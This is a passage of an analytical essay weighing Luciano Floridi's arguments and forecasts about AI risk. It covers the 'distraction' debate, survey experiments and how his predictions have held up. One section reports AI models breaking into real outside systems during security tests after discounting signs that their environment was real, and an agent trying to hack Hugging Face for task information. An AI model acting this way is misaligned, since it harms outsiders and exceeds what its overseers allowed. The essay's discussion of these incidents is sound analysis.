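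The argument became much more common in 2023. That June, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Both lines resemble what Floridi had written seven or eight years earlier, though nothing indicates that either publication took them from him.

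### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

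The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

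As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the changes in those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

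| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
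| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. This also counts against Floridi's picture of a rich world preoccupied with superintelligence, at least for ordinary Americans.

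The experiments leave much of Floridi's claim untested, however. A participant can give every danger a ten, whereas a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. The studies included a ranking task, which is closer to a forced choice, but the main article reports no separate figures for it. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. And Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on harms from AI, while Floridi was at least as worried about poverty and war. They asked participants how important other social issues were, but the main article doesn't report the answers.

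People who liked the finding sometimes overstated it. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It says the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

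The evidence on institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, partly because it overlooked smaller models. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it kept their funding. But the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues excuse this by arguing that international meetings suit global problems.

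This evidence is enough to reject the strong claim that concern about existential risk has pushed present harms off the agenda. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how much money and legislation present harms would have attracted otherwise. It also comes from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't settle whether Floridi was right about 2016, when far fewer people were paying attention to either kind of risk.

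Critics also disagree about whom the fear benefits. The Nature editorial held that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening calls for regulation. Yampolskiy suspects that companies have a motive to deny the danger, and compares developers who do so to tobacco firms that denied the harm of cigarettes. A company could encourage the fear or deny the danger, depending on which rules it hoped to avoid, so its motives are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

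### Does anyone have to choose?

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that the two concerns can share research and regulation. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the experiments, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports a stronger reply, that reducing present harms also reduces existential risk, because the harm existing systems do to politics and society can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Floridi could welcome this argument, since it puts his priorities first without requiring belief in superintelligence.

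Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that AI safety is "in no way an either-or issue", because many technical problems matter for both present and future systems. But they later write that short-term issues "may not hold the same weight over time". They also argue that safe superintelligence could solve humanity's other problems, including other threats to its existence, so work on it indirectly helps with everything else. These claims put superintelligence ahead of short-term issues. They will not persuade Floridi, who denies that superintelligence is coming and objects that this kind of reasoning neglects people who are suffering now.

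Floridi's slogan, that the problem is "Humanity At Large", suggests a different way to avoid the choice. If AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, curbing those failings would deal with every danger, and nobody would need to study superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. They reply that someone has to study the extreme cases to know which failings matter most. They add that counting every possible accident as a human failing makes the argument true but useless for deciding what to do. Both objections apply to Floridi's slogan. He can fairly answer that most of the failings are already well known, and that governments have done too little about them.

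Even if the two camps cooperate, they still have to choose between some kinds of work. Swoboda and colleagues concede that cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data might do nothing against an existential threat. Floridi's argument depends on agendas and money being limited, and they are. Bostrom accepts such limits too. In a passage that Simeone discusses, he recommends working on "elastic" problems, where a little extra effort makes a large difference. He writes that world peace would be highly desirable, but so many people already work on it that a few more would hardly matter. By that test, superintelligence was a good choice in 2016 because so few people were working on it. But effort spent on a danger that will never arise is wasted however few people work on it, so the test can persuade only someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely enough to matter.

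## How have the essay's forecasts held up?

Only one of Floridi's forecasts in the texts of 2015, 2016 and 2022 has a deadline, and whether several others have held up depends on what he meant by a word such as "step" or "problem". The table gives a score for each claim that events could have tested by December 2026, or two scores where a claim has two reasonable readings.

| Claim | Version | Score |
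|---|---|---|
| No program will win the Loebner Prize gold medal before 16 July 2018 | APA Newsletter, spring 2015 | Held |
| Machines will outperform people at more and more tasks | 2015 and all later versions | Held |
| A Roomba will never book itself a holiday with Floridi's credit card | Financial Times, January 2016 | Held for the vacuum cleaner, failed for software in general |
| Existing technology is not a step towards full-blown AI | Financial Times, January 2016 | Failed if this means performance, cannot be scored if it means understanding |
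| AI will disrupt, eliminate and create millions of jobs | Aeon, May 2016 | Cannot be scored, as it has no date |
| People, not their technology, will remain the problem | 2015, January 2016 and 2022 | Held for misuse, failed for "not our technology" |
| AI will stay at the level of the chatbot Tay for any realistically foreseeable future | Enlarged version, 2022 | Failed |
| True AI will come "not now, not never" | Enlarged version, 2022 | Cannot be scored |

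### The bet and the Turing test

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said many people in AI believed a computer would pass the Turing test within five years. In the 2015 paper, Floridi responded by betting a plateful of aubergine, which he hates. He promised to eat it if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018, five years to the day after Schmidt spoke. He wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would accept the bet, each naming a food they disliked.

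Floridi won the bet. The gold medal was a harder target than the one Schmidt had described, because the organisers reserved it for a program that could also handle sound and images, but no program won the silver medal for text alone either. Floridi's prediction was public, had a deadline, and went against the view of a man who was well placed to know. A three-year bet is weak evidence about the next ten years, but in 2022 Floridi drew a longer-term conclusion from it. He called the Turing test "a really, very low bar", said that no AI had ever passed it, and complained that programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s.

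Within three years, programs passed the Turing test, as Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and tested two groups, undergraduates and paid online participants. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. When instructed to play a particular human character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked over the real human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was picked 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the humans it faced. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns a user's statements back into questions, was picked 23% of the time.

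Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average questioner would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Floridi reversed the figure in the Financial Times column, writing that the machine passes if the judge cannot tell the difference 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met this stricter standard too.

Floridi could still object to the judges. He had judged the Loebner contest himself and complained in 2015 that questioners wasted their turns on questions such as "Do you like ice cream?", where any answer is uninformative. A panel of experts with an hour each would be harder to fool. GPT-4.5 also won only 36% of the time without instructions to play a character. But these objections concern how hard the test is, and Floridi had already said that it required very little.

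### The Roomba and the parking space

The holiday example in the Financial Times column is about a Roomba vacuum cleaner, and read literally it still holds, since Roombas do not book holidays. Floridi used it to show that more computing power does not turn a machine with one skill into a machine with others. As a claim about software in general, it failed in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to do chores such as booking travel. Operator handed control back to its user to enter payment details, but as a precaution, not because the software was incapable of entering them. By September 2026, Floridi himself was listing "draft a holiday budget" among the things AI does, in *Luciano Floridi*, an interview with ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. No machine has booked a holiday because it wanted one, so the claim still holds if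 Floridi meant that, but the example would then be about desire rather than skill.

The other example in the column is a question from the Loebner Prize. A judge described a car that would not fit into a parking space because "it was too small", and asked what was too small. The winning program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Floridi used this as evidence that there had been "no progress", but made no forecast from it. The question was well chosen, because answering it requires some knowledge of cars and spaces as well as grammar. Computer scientists had already proposed a test made up of such questions, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models were scoring above 90% on it by 2019. The example was therefore out of date within about three years, though Floridi was still writing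 in 2022 that programs failed on the old trick questions.

### "Not a step towards" true AI

Floridi's most important forecast is that existing technology does not lead to true AI. He wrote in Aeon that "we should not lose sleep over the possible appearance of some ultraintelligence", as quoted on Benzon's blog, New Savanna (2017). He later became more definite. In the Aeon essay he took Tay to represent the state of AI "today", and in 2022 he extended this to "today and for any realistically foreseeable future". The 2022 version cites newspaper reports from June of that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In a Spanish-language essay on ChatGPT and its rivals, Floridi (2023) granted that they process text with extraordinary success, often indistinguishably from people, but maintained that they neither reason nor understand and are no step towards any science-fiction AI.

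By late 2026, AI could do far more than pick up insults on Twitter. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The result fits another of Floridi's forecasts, from 2022, that machines would perform some tasks "beyond our abilities".

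AI research itself bears more directly on Good's intelligence explosion. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), although the lab's chief said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains there. AI has begun to help improve AI, as in the loop Good described, but nobody yet knows whether each round of improvement will be faster than the last or whether the gains will flatten out along an S-curve, as Floridi expects of exponential growth.

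Some forecasters expect AI to advance quickly. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a group known for a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Floridi has good reasons for distrusting predictions about AI, but the experts he liked to quote had all expected too much too soon. When the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he found that most people had expected too little. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for true AI, which Floridi mocked, is now later than some other forecasts.

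On the performance reading, the "no step" claim has failed. The same family of methods that answers the parking-space question now proves theorems and runs experiments, and a technology that does part of the work of improving AI is a step towards Good's machine, even if nobody ever builds it. This doesn't vindicate the Singularitarians, because no machine yet far surpasses people at everything. "Not now, not never" therefore remains open. (Read literally, the double negative means that true AI will come, but Floridi plainly meant the opposite.) On the other reading, a step towards true AI would be a step towards a machine that understands, and this evidence doesn't settle whether anyone has taken one.

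### Are people still the problem?

Floridi was right that misuse and social disruption would become large problems. In 2016 he worried about machines that nudge people. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The danger depends on how people use it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

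The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, calculated in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that does not prove chatbots caused it. Floridi now plays down the threat. He told ISSNAF that warnings of a jobs apocalypse have an "abysmal record", and pointed out that Amazon first blamed AI for about 30,000 office redundancies, then said AI was not behind the vast majority of them. He thinks the skills employers want are changing faster than the number of jobs. He may be right, but that view provides no figure for checking his 2016 forecast about millions of jobs.

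The second half of his claim, that the problem is "not our technology", has held up less well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. According to Il Foglio's *The Hugging Face hack and the digital Prometheus* (2026), an experimental OpenAI agent had also tried to get information for its task by hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

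Floridi can fairly say that people made mistakes in these cases, since people misconfigured the tests and trained the models. Il Foglio even treats the OpenAI incident as a reason for confidence, because its causes were found and shared. Yet nobody in Anthropic's tests wanted the models to attack outsiders, so stupidity and malice among users do not explain what happened. The models had a goal and the skill to pursue it, but took too little account of whom they might harm. This failure is much closer to Russell's warning than to the Terminator. It requires no consciousness and is how agency without intelligence would look if it went wrong.

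The incidents fell far short of a catastrophe. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR gave as its best guess that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. METR's main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and it put less weight on safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave. This supports Floridi's calm about the present, but it does little to support his forecast for the "foreseeable future", because capabilities are changing faster than the other factors.

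### What Floridi says now

None of this has led Floridi to withdraw the argument. Asked in Public Seminar in 2025 whether Searle's critique of computers still held after the advances in neural networks, he answered, "Absolutely." In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, Fontevecchia (2026) reports that Floridi held the same view of AI in September 2026. The headline quotes him as saying that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to hold it back.

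Floridi stated his view most firmly in the ISSNAF interview of the same month. He said that AI systems now translate, diagnose and "do advanced maths" "without understanding anything whatsoever", and that his phone plays superb chess but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot. He described enthusiasm and catastrophism as allies because both rest on the belief that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing people. He allowed himself a loud "I told you so", saying that he had argued this in an Italian column in February 2020 and had not changed his mind.

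Floridi supported this with his experience on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance. His experience shows that the group had plenty to do without considering a rogue superintelligence, but not that its agenda was complete. The group also did its work before any lab had to explain why its models had broken into other people's computers.

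Floridi's tone has shifted a little. In the Aeon essay, he argued that people should not be afraid of AI. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (10 November 2026), he says people ought to have a "good fear" of AI because it is an extremely powerful tool. He says the real fears are who controls what, the data and the environmental impact. He now accepts fear as a reasonable response to AI, but still directs it at the people and companies in charge.

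### Could anything prove him wrong?

Floridi can keep his forecast despite all these events because he now holds that a machine's output is not evidence of the process behind it. He told Public Seminar that clean dishes on his table do not show whether he or the dishwasher washed them. Likewise, we learn "nothing, and I mean nothing" about how a text was produced from the fact that it reads like a person's. If true AI requires understanding, and no performance is evidence of understanding, then no performance can refute the forecast that true AI will not arrive. Even a machine that cured cancer and ran a government would not refute it. In 2015, Floridi had himself criticized the Singularitarians for holding a belief that was irrefutable, "like all views based on faith".

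The comparison is a little unfair to him, because in 2022 he did name things that would count. He called the Turing test "a way to check whether AI is getting any closer", and compared it to a driving test: someone who fails is not a safe driver, but someone who passes may still be an unsafe one. Passing is thus necessary for intelligence and not sufficient. That sounds as if a pass proves nothing, but by the rules of probability it has to count for something. If every thinking program would pass, then

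P(thinks, given that it passes) = P(thinks) / P(passes).

Suppose someone gives a program one chance in 1,000 of thinking and one chance in 50 of passing. If it passes, the chance that it thinks rises to one in 20. That chance would stay almost the same only if a pass had been nearly certain. If the program had 99 chances in 100 of passing, for example, the chance that it thinks would rise only to about one in 990. Floridi's position since ChatGPT amounts to this second case, since he argues that people have discovered that mindless programs can pass and that a pass is therefore no longer informative. But in 2022 he was citing the failures as a sign that AI was getting no closer, so he can't have thought a pass nearly certain then. His argument also assumes that the programs that now pass are mindless, which is the question the test was meant to help answer.

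Floridi also wrote in 2022 that he would have reason to worry if someone pointed to anything in computer science that made ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible". Agents that complete nearly half of the research tasks a leading lab gives them would seem to meet that condition on Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which Floridi quotes in the same article, but they do not meet it on Floridi's own definition.

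Evidence about what happens inside the machines might be a better test than evidence about what they produce. Floridi's comparison with a jigsaw of white pieces is a claim about what the machine has to work with. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) tested something similar in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Inside the network they found a record of which pieces stood where, and when they altered the record, the model changed its moves to suit the altered board. In Floridi's terms, the model had worked out some of the picture from the white side. Floridi could reply, as Searle would, that an internal board is only more syntax. But then nothing inside the machine could count against him either, and "true AI is utterly implausible" would be a thesis about the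 word "understanding" rather than a forecast.

Floridi argues that the distinction between acting and understanding has practical consequences. He told ISSNAF that a system that acts without understanding cannot answer for what it does, so the people who designed, bought and deployed it remain responsible. This is a good reason to keep the distinction in view, because a company whose agent breaks into a stranger's network would benefit if the public blamed the agent.

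But responsibility does not depend on the distinction as heavily as he suggests. A hospital is responsible for its surgeons' mistakes even though surgeons understand surgery, and lawmakers could hold AI companies liable whatever goes on inside their models. The defence also concerns who should pay for the damage. Knowing that the next model won't understand what it is doing doesn't help an engineer work out how much damage it could do or whether anyone will be able to stop it.
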